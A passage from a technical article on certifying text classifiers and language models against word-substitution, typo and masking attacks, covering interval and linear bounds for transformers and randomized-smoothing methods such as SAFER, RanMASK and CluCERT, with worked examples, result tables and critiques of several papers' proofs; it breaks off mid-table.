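- **Products** of two uncertain numbers are largest and smallest when both numbers are at one of their limits. For $x$ in $[-1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[3, 4]$, the four combinations give $-3$, $-4$, $6$ and $8$, so the product is in $[-4, 8]$. A dot product is a sum of products, so its limits are the sums of their limits.
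- **Softmax** gives an item its largest weight when that item's score $z_c$ is at its upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits:

$$u = \frac{\exp(u_c)}{\exp(u_c) + \sum_{j \ne c} \exp(\ell_j)}$$

A classifier with two labels can output a single score that is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the interval for that score lies entirely on the correct side of zero, the text is certified.

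### Why the bounds are loose

Suppose a small network has one unit that computes $2a - b$ from the two coordinates of the embedding above. Interval bounds give it an upper limit of $2(1.0) - 0.1 = 1.9$ and a lower limit of $2(0.8) - 0.4 = 1.2$. The values for the three actual words are 1.8, 1.2 and 1.7, so the true range is $[1.2, 1.8]$. The upper limit is too high because it comes from the corner $(1.0, 0.1)$, which combines coordinates from different words and isn't the embedding of any of the three.

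This error is small, but later layers can enlarge it. Suppose a second unit computes $a + b$. ReLU leaves both units unchanged because their values are positive. The final layer subtracts the second unit from the first and adds 0.1. A positive score gives the correct label.

| Quantity | True range over the three words | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, $2a - b$ | $[1.2, 1.8]$ | $[1.2, 1.9]$ |
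| Second unit, $a + b$ | $[1.0, 1.2]$ | $[0.9, 1.4]$ |
| Final score | $[0.1, 0.8]$ | $[-0.1, 1.1]$ |

The final score is positive for every permitted word, so the network is robust on this input, but interval bounds can't certify this because the computed lower limit is $-0.1$.

Most of the error comes from the subtraction. The lower limit combines the smallest value of the first unit, which requires $a = 0.8$, with the largest value of the second, which requires $a = 1.0$. No word can have both values of $a$. Interval arithmetic keeps only the two end points for each unit, so it does not record that both units depend on the same coordinates.

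Bounds based on a network's sensitivity similarly loosen with depth. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the constant for two layers in sequence is at most the product of their constants. The true constant may be much lower, because the two layers may not stretch the same inputs most. If six layers each have a constant of 2, the product rule gives a bound of 64, even if the network is far less sensitive.

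### Training a network on its own bounds

Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify an ordinarily trained network, so Jia and colleagues included the bounds in training. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D} (1 - \kappa)\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + \kappa\, L^{U}_\theta(x, y)$$

where $L^{U}_\theta(x, y)$ is the computed upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions of $x$, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight it gets. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst variant that a search happens to find. This objective lowers a ceiling that no variant can exceed, so training pushes the network towards parameters that are robust and also easy to bound.

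Starting with the full boxes makes training harder, because the early bounds are very loose. Jia and colleagues therefore shrank each box towards the original word's embedding by a factor $\epsilon$ and raised $\epsilon$ steadily from 0 to 1:

$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow v(w_i)_j - \epsilon\,(v(w_i)_j - \ell_{ij}), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow v(w_i)_j + \epsilon\,(u_{ij} - v(w_i)_j)$$

If the original word in the example is at $(1.0, 0.2)$, the box at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is $[0.9, 1.0] \times [0.15, 0.3]$. For the convolutional network, the boxes grew over the first 40 passes through the data. Using full boxes from the start lowered this network's certified accuracy by about 5 points, and lowered that of a simpler network that averages the word embeddings by 22 points. Jia and colleagues also raised $\kappa$ gradually, to 0.8, but later found that keeping it fixed worked slightly better.

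How tightly a box fits a set of synonyms also depends on how their embeddings are arranged. Jia and colleagues added a small trainable layer that transforms each word's standard embedding before the box is computed. Without it, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2%. After training, the transformed embeddings had smaller boxes than the standard ones for 78.2% of the words with substitutes.

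### What certified training achieved

Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word and excluded any to which a language model gave far too low a probability in context. They trained without this filter, so the network had to resist more swaps than the attacker could make. They also deleted words outside the vocabulary from which the substitutes came, because an attacker could not have changed those words and the network's predictions might have been certified only because they relied on them.

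The table shows the results for the convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Data augmentation with random swaps | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Certified training | 74.2% | 75.0% |

After certified training, the network's robust accuracy must be between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack within the same threat model could lower the 75.0% figure by at most 0.8 percentage points. For the augmented network, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

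The genetic attack either fooled the certified network by changing a couple of words or failed, but it often fooled the ordinary network by changing many. Before the attack, the certified network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of the cases where the attack succeeded, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

Certified training reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in standard training. But once the network was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

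The method also worked on other tasks and networks. An attention-based network that judges whether one sentence follows from another had a certified accuracy of 72.4% and an accuracy under attack of 73.7% when the attacker could change only the second sentence. An LSTM, which reads a text word by word, did worse on IMDB, with a certified accuracy of 63.0%. It passes information through a long chain of calculations, and the bounds can get looser at each step.

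Interval-bound training can lower clean accuracy by much more than 8 points. When Bouri and colleagues compared defences on sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics, it reduced a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 72.6% to 63.1% and a bidirectional LSTM's from 74.7% to 54.3%.

Bouri and colleagues' own method, S-GBT, bounds the network's derivatives instead of its values. Let $M_j$ be the steepest slope of an output with respect to input coordinate $j$, and let $T_{jk}$ be the largest second derivative for coordinates $j$ and $k$. They prove that a change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by at most

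$$\sum_j M_j |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|$$

and they add both sets of limits to the training loss as penalties. But because $M_j$ already limits the slope everywhere, the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second only loosens it. Any benefit from penalising curvature must therefore come from its effect on training.

Bouri and colleagues call their results certified robust accuracy, but they measured accuracy under three attacks, not the share of texts proved robust. They also tested only texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. On IMDB, their convolutional network classified 79.4% of reviews correctly without an attack and 92.3% of those correctly under one of the attacks, which corresponds to about 73% of all reviews.

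### What transformers add

BERT and most later language models are transformers, which are built from layers of self-attention. For each word, a self-attention layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The output for each word is the weighted sum of all the words' values.

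Attention makes the output hard to bound for two reasons. First, it multiplies two uncertain numbers together, whereas a linear layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. Second, each word's output depends on every other word, so changing one word affects every position after a single layer.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first certification method for these networks. They bounded each value by linear functions of the input, which keep track of how different values depend on the same coordinates. In the small network above, the final score as a formula is

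$$(2a - b) - (a + b) + 0.1 = a - 2b + 0.1$$

Its lowest value over the same box is $0.8 - 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.1$. This is above zero, so the input that failed with interval bounds now has a certificate.

A product isn't linear, so Shi and colleagues enclosed it between two planes. If $x$ is at least $\ell_x$ and $y$ is between $\ell_y$ and $u_y$, then $(x - \ell_x)(y - \ell_y)$ and $(x - \ell_x)(u_y - y)$ can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives

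$$\ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x \ell_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x u_y$$

For $x$ in $[1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[3, 5]$, the lower plane is $3x + y - 3$ and the upper plane is $5x + y - 5$. At the midpoint $(1.5, 4)$, the product $xy$ is 6, and the planes give 5.5 and 6.5.

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with one to three layers, trained in the ordinary way on restaurant and film reviews. The attacker could move one word's embedding anywhere within a ball, and they looked for the largest radius at which the answer provably stayed the same. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that would change the answer. The table shows average distances for ten Yelp reviews of up to 32 words.

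| Layers | Radius certified with interval bounds | Radius certified with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrank the interval-bound radius by a factor of hundreds or more. The linear bounds certified much larger radii, but these also shrank, from 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer to 7% with three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to interval bounds, which work best on networks trained to keep them tight. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too difficult to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

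Linear bounds can still give strong guarantees for a small network when only one word changes. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied them to ordinary convolutional networks and LSTMs. For some IMDB reviews and one type of embedding, the certified radius was larger than the embedding space, so replacing any one word with any other, synonym or not, could not have changed the answer.

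### Tighter shapes for larger perturbations

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, certified average radii 28 times larger than earlier methods had managed. Their system, DeepT, uses zonotopes, which describe a set of points as a centre plus a sum of adjustable terms. In the running example, the box is

$$a = 0.9 + 0.1\alpha_1, \qquad b = 0.25 + 0.15\alpha_2, \qquad \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \in [-1, 1]$$

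The final score is then $0.5 + 0.1\alpha_1 - 0.3\alpha_2$, which again has a minimum of 0.1. Both units use the same $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, so the subtraction cancels what they have in common. Nonlinear operations such as softmax add new terms to cover the approximation error, so the software merges some terms to limit their number.

DeepT also uses the fact that softmax weights must add up to 1 (*Are Transformers More Robust?*, 2022). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first is always larger.

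With these improvements, Bonaert and colleagues were the first to certify transformers on long sentences in which the attacker could replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Later researchers tightened the bounds on individual operations. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives tighter bounds on softmax, which allowed attention networks to be certified on a larger share of inputs. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the planes that bound products. In the example with $x$ in $[1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[3, 5]$, a second valid upper plane is $3x + 2y - 6$. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, this plane gives the exact product, 6, while Shi and colleagues' plane gives 8. At $x =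 1$ and $y = 5$, Shi and colleagues' plane gives the exact product, 5, while the new one gives 7. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid upper bound, so Liu and colleagues used gradient steps to find the weights that give the final answer the largest guaranteed margin.

They compared their method with that of Shi and colleagues on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. The two methods certified similar radii with one layer, but with six layers the new method's radius was up to 3.6 times larger. These tests again changed only one word at a time. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as at "a very early stage".

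### The largest models certified so far

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes interval methods as difficult to scale to large models. As of late 2026, GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model whose output researchers have bounded from end to end without randomized smoothing. It is about a hundredth the size of the largest classifier in Howe and colleagues' adversarial training experiments. Zhang and colleagues reported the GPT-2 bound in September 2026. They used a type of zonotope and approximated the whole stack of layers with a single linear function of the input, plus an allowance for the error, which kept the number of terms from growing at each layer.

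Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that GPT-2's top next-token prediction would stay the same when every input embedding moved slightly. They succeeded for 45 of 50 texts when they compared the top prediction with only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of the 50 texts when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they tried to certify only which word received the most attention in one layer. They succeeded in 41% of cases, and each text took about 45 minutes.

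The GPT-2 small result is not a strict proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the error of the linear approximation by sampling and then doubled the estimate for safety. Sampling can miss the worst point, just as an attack can, though their own attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials on GPT-2 small and a much smaller BERT model. They also derived a strict limit on the error, but it is looser, and they did not use it for their main results. They calculated that the perturbations covered at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result does not protect against even one word swap.

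Strict proofs are possible for larger models if the attacker may change only a few words, because we can test every combination. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that for a fixed number of changes $r$, the number of variants grows only polynomially with the length of the text. A text with $n$ words and $v$ substitutes for each has $\binom{n}{r} v^r$ variants with exactly $r$ changed words. Testing them requires only the model's answers, so this approach works regardless of the model's internal structure.

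A 215-word review with eight substitutes per word has 1,720 variants with one word changed, about 1.5 million with two, about 840 million with three, and around 350 billion with four. Yang and colleagues fooled BERT on nearly 90% of IMDB reviews by changing an average of 4.5 words, so exhaustive testing becomes impractical at about the number of changes where attacks on long reviews usually succeed.

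## How does randomized smoothing certify large models?

Randomized smoothing uses only a classifier's answers, so the network's depth and size don't matter. The method makes many randomly altered copies of an input, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a short calculation proves that no permitted change to the input would change it.

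The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, which may still change its answer when one word changes. An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to classify every incoming text many times. Researchers first used the technique on images, adding random noise to the pixels. For text, they have mostly hidden words or replaced them with similar ones.

### Why a vote changes slowly

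Let $f$ be the original classifier, called the base classifier, and let $\Pi_x$ be the distribution of random variants of a text $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \Pi_x}\left(f(z) = c\right)$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the vote share of label $c$.

Suppose the software replaces "good" with a random choice from a list of ten words. An attacker changes "good" to "fine", which has its own list of ten, and the two lists share nine words. Nine times out of ten, the software picks a shared word, and the base classifier labels the resulting text as it would have before the attack. Only the remaining tenth of the votes can change, so no label's vote share can move by more than 0.10, however the base classifier labels text containing the one new word.

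### The condition for a certificate

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, turned this argument into a certificate against synonym swaps. Their method uses two lists for each word $w$. The attacker chooses from the synonym set $S(w)$, while the software draws its random replacements from a perturbation set $P_w$, which is usually larger. The overlap for a word is the shared fraction of the two perturbation sets after the attacker's most damaging swap:

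$$o_w = \min_{w' \in S(w)} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}$$

The software replaces each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker changes $R$ words, no vote share can move by more than

$$q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{R} o_{w_i}$$

where the product runs over the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. In the worst case, the leading label $y$ loses $q$ and the runner-up $b$ gains $q$. The leader stays ahead if $p_y - q > p_b + q$, which means

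$$p_y(x) - p_b(x) > 2q$$

Suppose a review has vote shares of 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative, a gap of 0.90. If the attacker can change three words with overlaps of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the product is 0.838 and $q$ is about 0.16. Twice that is 0.32, which is less than the gap, so the review has a certificate. If the attacker can change ten words with overlaps of 0.90, the product falls to 0.35 and $q$ rises to about 0.65. The gap would then have to exceed 1.30, which is impossible because it can't be larger than 1. When every overlap is 0.90, this review's certificate covers five changed words but not six.

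Ye and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible using the vote shares alone, because for any pair of vote shares, the worst case occurs for some base classifier.

Ye and colleagues can also let the attacker change every word in a review because of how they construct the perturbation sets. They linked each word to its synonyms, then to the synonyms of those, and so on, to form a group. A word's perturbation set is the $K$ members of its group that are most similar to it, or the whole group if it has fewer than $K$ members. In a group of $K$ or fewer words, every word has the same perturbation set, so the overlap is 1. Only words in larger groups reduce the product. Jia and colleagues had rejected merging whole groups because one of them contained both "good" and "terrible". The limit of $K$ words avoids this by giving each word in a large group only its closest neighbours.

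### Estimating the vote from a sample

A long review has far too many random variants to classify them all, so the software draws a sample and allows for bad luck. Ye and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With $n$ sampled variants, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible labels and an accepted error rate $\delta$, the observed gap must exceed

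$$2q + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{2n}}$$

They drew 5,000 variants per text and accepted an error rate of 1%. With two labels, the second term is then 0.046, so the three-word example needs an observed gap of about 0.37, which it easily exceeds. With 500 variants, the term would be 0.146. A larger sample shrinks this term but doesn't change $q$.

The certificate is therefore statistical. A text that is not robust still has a chance of up to 1% of being certified because of an unlucky sample. Interval bounds have no such error and need much less computation. Jia and colleagues used them to certify 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while SAFER needs five million classifications for the same number.

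A smoothed classifier can abstain when no label has a clear lead. Suppose 60 of 100 variants get one label and 40 get another. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 5.7% of the time, so a classifier using a 5% significance level would abstain. With a split of 600 to 400, it would return the majority label. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, and someone has to decide what to do with the text.

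### SAFER's results on film and product reviews

With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' interval-bound method. The test used 1,250 reviews, so the difference is only 18 reviews. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% for their method, but with different synonym sets and test reviews. SAFER's advantage was larger on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, at 24.92% against 14.00%, though both figures are low.

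SAFER's main benefit is that it also works with better models. Ye and colleagues applied it to BERT, which interval bounds could not handle, and certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews. An undefended BERT classifier scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. But the certificate doesn't fully cover TextFooler, because that attack normally accepts replacements with a similarity of 0.7 or more, while SAFER's synonym sets require at least 0.8.

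A base classifier trained only on ordinary text may do badly on text with random replacements, so Ye and colleagues made random replacements in the training texts too. The size of the perturbation sets still matters a great deal, as their results for the convolutional network show.

| Largest perturbation set, $K$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 points |
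| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 points |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 points |

Small sets of replacement words preserve the review's meaning but overlap less, so many correct answers have no certificate. With sets of up to 1,000 words, nearly every correct answer has a certificate, but the replacements are so loosely related to the original words that the classifier gets a third of the reviews wrong.

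### Masking words instead of replacing them

SAFER's guarantee depends on knowing the attacker's synonym list, but a real attacker may use another list or misspell words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed this requirement with RanMASK, which replaces randomly chosen words with a mask symbol, classifies the resulting text, and repeats this many times before taking a vote. BERT and RoBERTa handle the missing words fairly well because they were pretrained to predict masked words, and Zeng and colleagues trained them further on masked texts.

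Suppose a text has $h$ words, the software keeps $k$ of them at random, and an attacker has changed $d$. The chance that none of the changed words is among those kept is

$$1 - \Delta = \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

When the mask hides every word the attacker changed, the masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the original text, so it gets the same label. An attack can change at most a fraction $\Delta$ of the votes, so $\Delta$ plays the same role as $q$ in SAFER.

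For a 44-word news item with four words kept and five changed, the chance is

$$\frac{39 \cdot 38 \cdot 37 \cdot 36}{44 \cdot 43 \cdot 42 \cdot 41} \approx 0.61$$

and $\Delta$ is about 0.39. The correct label is certain to win if it keeps more than half the votes, so its original vote share must be above 0.89. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the attacker wrote in place of the five words. The certificate covers synonyms, misspellings and unrelated words alike.

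*RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank search results. Masking doesn't cover deleted words, which is why Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete random words instead of masking them. (They also calculate that Text-CRS, another smoothing method, guarantees nothing against general edits once a text is longer than two words.)

Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,000 masked copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes a lower limit on the label's true vote share from the exact binomial distribution. If 4,750 of the 5,000 copies get the same label, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.945.

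RanMASK was tested with RoBERTa on AG News, a set of short news items on four topics, and SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The median radius is the largest number of changed words for which at least half the texts have a certificate.

| Words masked | AG News clean accuracy | AG News reported median radius | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
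| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |

The news classifier loses only about 5 points when the software masks 90% of the words, because many words in a news item indicate its topic. The sentiment of a short sentence, however, may depend on one word, such as "love". At the same masking rate, that word is missing from nine copies in ten, and the base classifier does no better than guessing.

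The reported radii appear to be one word too high. At a masking rate of 40%, a single changed word remains visible in 60% of the copies, and the predicted label could change in all of them. Certifying even one word therefore requires a masking rate above 50%, yet the table gives a radius of 1 at 40%. The published pseudocode would explain this, because it raises $d$ until the condition fails and then returns that value instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments used the same procedure, the best median radii should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar process, also gives a radius of 1 at a masking rate of only 10%.

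When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK themselves, they tried masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95% and reported the best for each dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy without smoothing | Clean accuracy with RanMASK | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 |
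| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 |

Sentiment classification again lost the most accuracy, and its certified radius was among the smallest. The six-word radii for spam and unreliable news are the largest the method can certify at the 90% masking rate used. In a long text, the chance of hiding all $d$ changed words is roughly $0.9^d$, which is 0.53 for six words and 0.48 for seven, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a seventh word. At a masking rate of 95%, the limit is about 13 words, but the base classifier receives only one word in twenty.

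### An estimate inside the proof

Zeng and colleagues also loosened the condition for a certificate, from $p_c - \Delta > 0.5$ to

$$p_c(x) - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of correct labels among the copies of the original text that show at least one of the words the attacker will change. The idea is sound because an attacker can only take away votes that the correct label already had. But $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks, and the software doesn't have that information.

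Zeng and colleagues replaced $\beta$ with the overall vote share $p_c$ after finding that the two were very close for randomly chosen positions. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. If a review's label depends on a few strong words, copies that include those words get the correct label more often than the rest, so the true $\beta$ for those positions is higher than $p_c$.

In the 44-word example, the estimate lowers the vote share needed for a certificate from 0.89 to 0.83. A text with a vote share of 0.85 would receive a certificate that a well-chosen attack might break. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that the image method on which RanMASK is based sets $\beta$ to 1, which is safe whichever words an attacker changes.

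Setting $\beta$ to 1 also gives the best bound that can be proved from the vote share alone. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows this by treating the worst case as a knapsack problem. An opponent may choose any base classifier that gives the correct label its observed vote share on the original text. To leave as few correct votes as possible after the attack, the opponent ranks the variants by how likely they are after the attack relative to before, and makes the classifier correct on the lowest-ranked ones until the vote share is used up. With masking, variants that show one of the original words at a changed position can't occur after the attack. These variants take up $\Delta$ of the vote share, which leaves $p_c - \Delta$.

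The same calculation works for other kinds of random change, including replacing tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary. With random replacement, a harmful-prompt detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. GPT-4o's parameters are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI could try to compute interval bounds for it. Attackers can add twenty tokens, though, which is far more than this radius covers.

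### Letting the model fill in the gaps

Zeng and colleagues trained their classifiers on masked text. Users who can only prompt a large language model can't train it this way, and without that training its answers get worse as more words are masked. Zhang and colleagues introduced self-denoised smoothing, in which the language model first replaces the masks with plausible words and then classifies the completed text.

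Filling in the masked words doesn't weaken the proof, because the model uses only the unmasked words to do it. If every changed word is masked, the original and attacked texts still lead to the same completed text and the same label. The filling step and the classifier together act as a new base classifier that tolerates masks better.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested the method on Alpaca, an open language model, without further training. When the masking rate was 70% or more, they deleted the masks instead of filling them, since a model given so few words may produce a sentence with a different meaning. When an attacker could change 5% of the words, the method's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These seem to be relative gains, not percentage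 points, and were measured on 100 test texts per dataset.

Ji and colleagues also report gains when the attacker may change as little as 1% of the words, but on short texts this often means no words at all. A typical SST-2 sentence has about 19 words, and 4% of 19 is less than one, so there is usually nothing to certify at limits of 4% or below. The best masking rate for RanMASK on SST-2 was therefore 10% at those limits and 80% from 5% upwards. On the longer AG News texts, the best rate jumped at a limit of 3%.

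The filling step also raised accuracy on unaltered text, and by more under attack. On SST-2, Alpaca's accuracy was 89% without smoothing, 84% with RanMASK and 90% with self-denoising. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, it was 52%, 52.5% and 64.5%. Ji and colleagues masked only 5% of words in these attack tests, which is far too few for a certificate. Voting by itself can also make an attack less effective if the attack relies on small changes in the model's scores.

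Filling in the masked words adds time to an already slow method. Ji and colleagues used 500 masked copies to certify each text, and each copy can need one model call to fill the gaps and another to classify the result. They name running time as the method's main limitation.

### Clustering and pruning the samples

A language model may fill a gap with a word that reverses the sentence's meaning, making that sample's vote misleading. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to remove such samples before the vote, using a five-step method released in December 2025.

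1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the software keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The software selects random positions in the shortened text and replaces the words there with synonyms, taken mainly from WordNet, a dictionary of related words.
3. A BERT model converts each altered text into an embedding. The software groups similar embeddings into clusters and keeps only the largest cluster.
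4. The language model classifies the remaining texts. If the two leading labels are too close, the system abstains.
5. Otherwise, the software computes confidence limits on the vote shares and finds the largest number of changes for which the leader's margin exceeds $2\gamma\Delta$. The factor $\gamma$ is meant to limit how often the label changes when a changed word survives.

Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on GPT-3.5 with 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave the older methods the same shortened texts and compared the average certified radius, measured in words.

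| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Switching to synonyms accounts for more of the improvement over self-denoising than clustering does, and it also saves time. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 altered texts per input, so classifying each input takes up to 1,000 model calls, or about two million for the 2,000 examples in one dataset. Self-denoising needs further calls to fill in the masks. CluCERT looks up synonyms instead and was about 6.8 times as fast.

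The radii are harder to accept as guarantees because they apply to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. A single edit to the full text could change how the model ranks the words, and so replace several words in the shortened version.

The factor $\gamma$ has the same weakness as RanMASK's $\beta$. Wang and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a worst case over all permitted changes, but in practice they set it equal to the vote share, assuming that the attacker's choice of words is independent of the classifier's answers.

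The synonym step also violates the proof's assumption that two texts give the same altered version whenever the software replaces every word on which they differ. The assumption holds if a model fills the gap from the surrounding words, but a dictionary can offer synonyms only for the word that was there. If the attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", the software will pick a synonym of "polite". SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the two words' synonym lists overlap, but CluCERT's bound has no term for this overlap.

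The bound on $\Delta$ also doesn't cover pruning, because it describes the votes of all the random variants, not just those of a selected cluster. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius if it raises the correct label's vote share and lowers the others. They don't prove that clustering changes the vote shares this way, or that an attacked text would lead to the same selection.

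## Can a proof cover typing errors, insertions and deletions?

The certificates described so far mostly assume that the attacker replaces words without changing their number or order. Researchers have also proved robustness to misspellings, insertions and deletions, but these proofs usually cover only a few edits, and the strictest apply only to small networks.

Interval bounds fail on insertions because they use a separate box for each position in the text. If an attacker turns "a good film" into "really a good film", the first position holds "really" instead of "a", the second holds "a" instead of "good", and the fourth word has no box at all. Making every box large enough for any word doesn't help, because the boxes would then contain every text of that length, including texts that deserve a different label.

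Masking fails for a similar reason. It doesn't change the length of a text, so every masked copy of a 44-word text has 44 symbols. If an attacker inserts one word, every masked copy of the new text has 45. The original and attacked texts therefore have no masked copies in common, and the vote on one gives no information about the vote on the other.

Character edits also create far more variants than synonym swaps do. A text of $m$ characters from an alphabet of $v$ symbols allows $m(v-1)$ replacements, $m$ deletions and $(m+1)v$ insertions, or $(2m+1)v$ single edits in total. With 100 characters and 60 symbols, that is about 12,000 edits (and slightly fewer distinct texts, because some edits give the same result). Two edits give around 70 million variants. The same text has perhaps 18 words, so with eight synonyms for each, there are only 144 single-word swaps.

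### Keyboard typos

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) kept the text's length fixed and certified robustness to one common kind of misspelling. Their attacker could replace each letter only with one particular neighbouring letter on an American keyboard. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three.

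An ordinary box is too loose for this threat model because it allows every letter to change at once. Suppose a unit in the first layer sums contributions from ten letters, and each typo can raise its value by 1. The box gives an upper limit of 10 on the increase, even if the attacker can make only three typos and so raise the value by at most 3.

Huang and colleagues therefore used a tighter shape. They took the embeddings of all the versions with one typo and moved each of them three times as far from the original text. If $x$ is the original and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the changes made by three typos, then

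$$x + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(x + 3d_1) + (x + 3d_2) + (x + 3d_3)\right]$$

so a text with three typos is an average of three of the moved points. The convex hull of the original and the moved points thus contains every text with up to three typos. A linear unit reaches its highest value at a corner of the hull, so the upper limit in the example is 3, which is exact. The later layers use the ordinary interval rules.

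The table shows results for single sentences from film reviews, each with up to three typos. The sentences were short enough to check exhaustively, which took up to 1.4 million classifications per sentence. HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every variant is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
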